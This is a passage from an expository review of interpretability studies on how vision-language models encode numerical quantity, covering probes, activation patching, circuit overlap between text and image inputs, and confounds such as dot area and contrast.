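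The periodic features show how two conditions can contain compatible information in different places. Sums in text and in pictures both produced periodic patterns, but the planes containing them hardly overlapped. For addition, the overlap averaged 0.0076 on a scale from 0 to 1 and peaked at 0.093. Juan and colleagues report that within text, a probe trained on the answers to additions worked well on subtractions, and vice versa, although the periodic planes of the two operations also aligned only weakly. This transfer was between operations, not between text and pictures. A probe can succeed if the conditions share any informative directions, periodic or not. In Gemma, the 11 most periodic directions in the subspace produced only about 23% of its effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

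These measurements come from layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. By then, the model has read the picture and done most or all of the calculation, so the common arrangement represents answers rather than the numbers shown. The pictures contained printed numerals but no sets of objects, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model uses the same magnitude code for both.

### Reading a picture takes different components

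Text and pictures have much less in common at earlier stages. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the circuits for five tasks in three vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One task covered pictured quantities by having the models count objects in a picture or the matching words in a list. Another covered pictured digits by having them do sums that were either typed or printed in an image.

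The researchers divided each circuit into the components that process the data (the picture or list), those that process the question, and those that produce the answer at the last token. They corrected the overlap for chance and averaged it over models and tasks. The overlap was close to zero for the data components, 12% for the question components and 38% for the answer components, and 18% overall.

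They then swapped parts of the circuits between text and pictures. Swapping the parts that handled the question or the answer made little difference, so different components can evidently do the same job. Swapping the parts that handled the data made performance fall as low as it did with random components. This happened in every task, so pictured digits needed their own processing just as pictured objects did, even though the language model had already learned typed digits.

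The vectors for parts of a picture became more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, but by then the tokens that produce the answer had already received the information they use from the picture. When Nikankin and colleagues copied the later vectors back into earlier layers, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. The same procedure usually helped less with text, so extra processing probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

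### Where is the quantity signal?

A vision-language model that miscounts dots may have failed to register the quantity or to convert it into a number word or numeral. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tried to locate the problem by training linear probes at each stage of seven models to read the number of dots in a picture. The probes could read the number from early layers of the vision encoder in both good and bad counters. The two groups differed mainly in the later layers of the language component, where the number stayed readable in the better models but quickly faded in the others.

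Activation patching shows a similar flow of information. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of dots but otherwise kept the same layout, and copied activations from one image to the other in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before layer 15, copying the activations at the image tokens changed the answer. After that, their effect fell sharply and the last prompt token became the main influence, peaking at layer 23. The correct number appeared among the model's ten most likely tokens between layers 19 and 26, and became the most likely in the last two layers.

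A model could therefore have a usable quantity signal but no reliable way to turn it into symbols. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation by training a small model to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones in pictures of a Go board only up to 49. It learned both tasks perfectly. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, its accuracy was zero, although it had learned all the numerals it needed. Its wrong answers were often 49, 5 or 6, or blank, whereas an approximate magnitude should have produced numbers close to the correct one.

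In another task, the model saw a board and a list of characters and had to say whether they contained the same number of items. The training pictures again had no more than 49 stones, but on boards with 50 to 99, the model was still right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This ability to compare quantities without being able to name them resembles that of the isolated right hemisphere in Dehaene's model, which has a magnitude code but no path to words. But the list was also a set of items to count, so the task only required matching two quantities, not connecting a quantity with a numeral.

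Pang and colleagues explain their results with the fractured magnitude hypothesis, which says that the model represents magnitude separately for pictures and text, with no common number space. They found that the attention heads most important for counting in the two media did not overlap in 73.58% of cases. However, different heads can write to the same directions in the residual stream, so this doesn't show that the representations are separate. The successful comparisons are also hard to explain unless the two magnitudes are at least partly compatible. If the model lacked a link between pictured quantities and numerals, that would explain the results without two separate magnitude codes.

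### Number or visual cue?

The quantity signal may also be weaker than these probes suggest. Pang and colleagues' probe classified each board position separately as holding a black stone or not, and the researchers then added up the results themselves. The total was almost perfect for up to 120 stones, but this shows only that the encoder could tell black stones from everything else, not that the network represented their number.

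Fu, Li and colleagues used probes that read the number directly, but trained them on dots of a fixed size, so the total area of the dots grew in proportion to their number. A probe that measured area instead would have worked just as well. Their benchmark also contains pictures with a fixed total area, and testing the same probes on those would help to separate number from area. Che and colleagues warn that on simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the picture.

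Controlling for area may not be enough. Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, broke images of dots down into waves of light and dark and added up the strength of the waves. At a fixed contrast, this total depended very little on the size, spacing or shape of the items, but it rose steadily with their number:

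total strength ∝ n^0.47

Going from two dots to three raises the total by about 21%. A network could therefore estimate number well from simple image features, without separating the image into objects.

In the human brain, activity in early visual areas followed this total slightly better than number. In later areas, including parts of the parietal cortex, responses tuned to particular numbers followed number better. Paul and colleagues also found that the published responses of two older neural networks followed the total more closely than number. Number information that can be decoded from a vision encoder's early layers may likewise be closer to the signal in early visual areas than to a magnitude code.

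Probes may also be able to read a number before the network uses it. In Huang and Chang's counting network, probes could read the count by the middle layers from the token that summarises the whole image, but replacing that token's activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

These objections affect the dots-to-digits result much less than the probes. Three dots and three spheres both have more edges and contrast than two, which could explain why many encoders use similar directions for them. A handwritten 3 does not have 50% more of any visual feature than a handwritten 2. Although the link between dots and digits in CLIP and SigLIP is weak, it is therefore better evidence of a common representation of number than the much stronger link between dots and spheres. Researchers could test it further with steps between other digits, and with dots whose total wave strength stays constant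 as their number changes.
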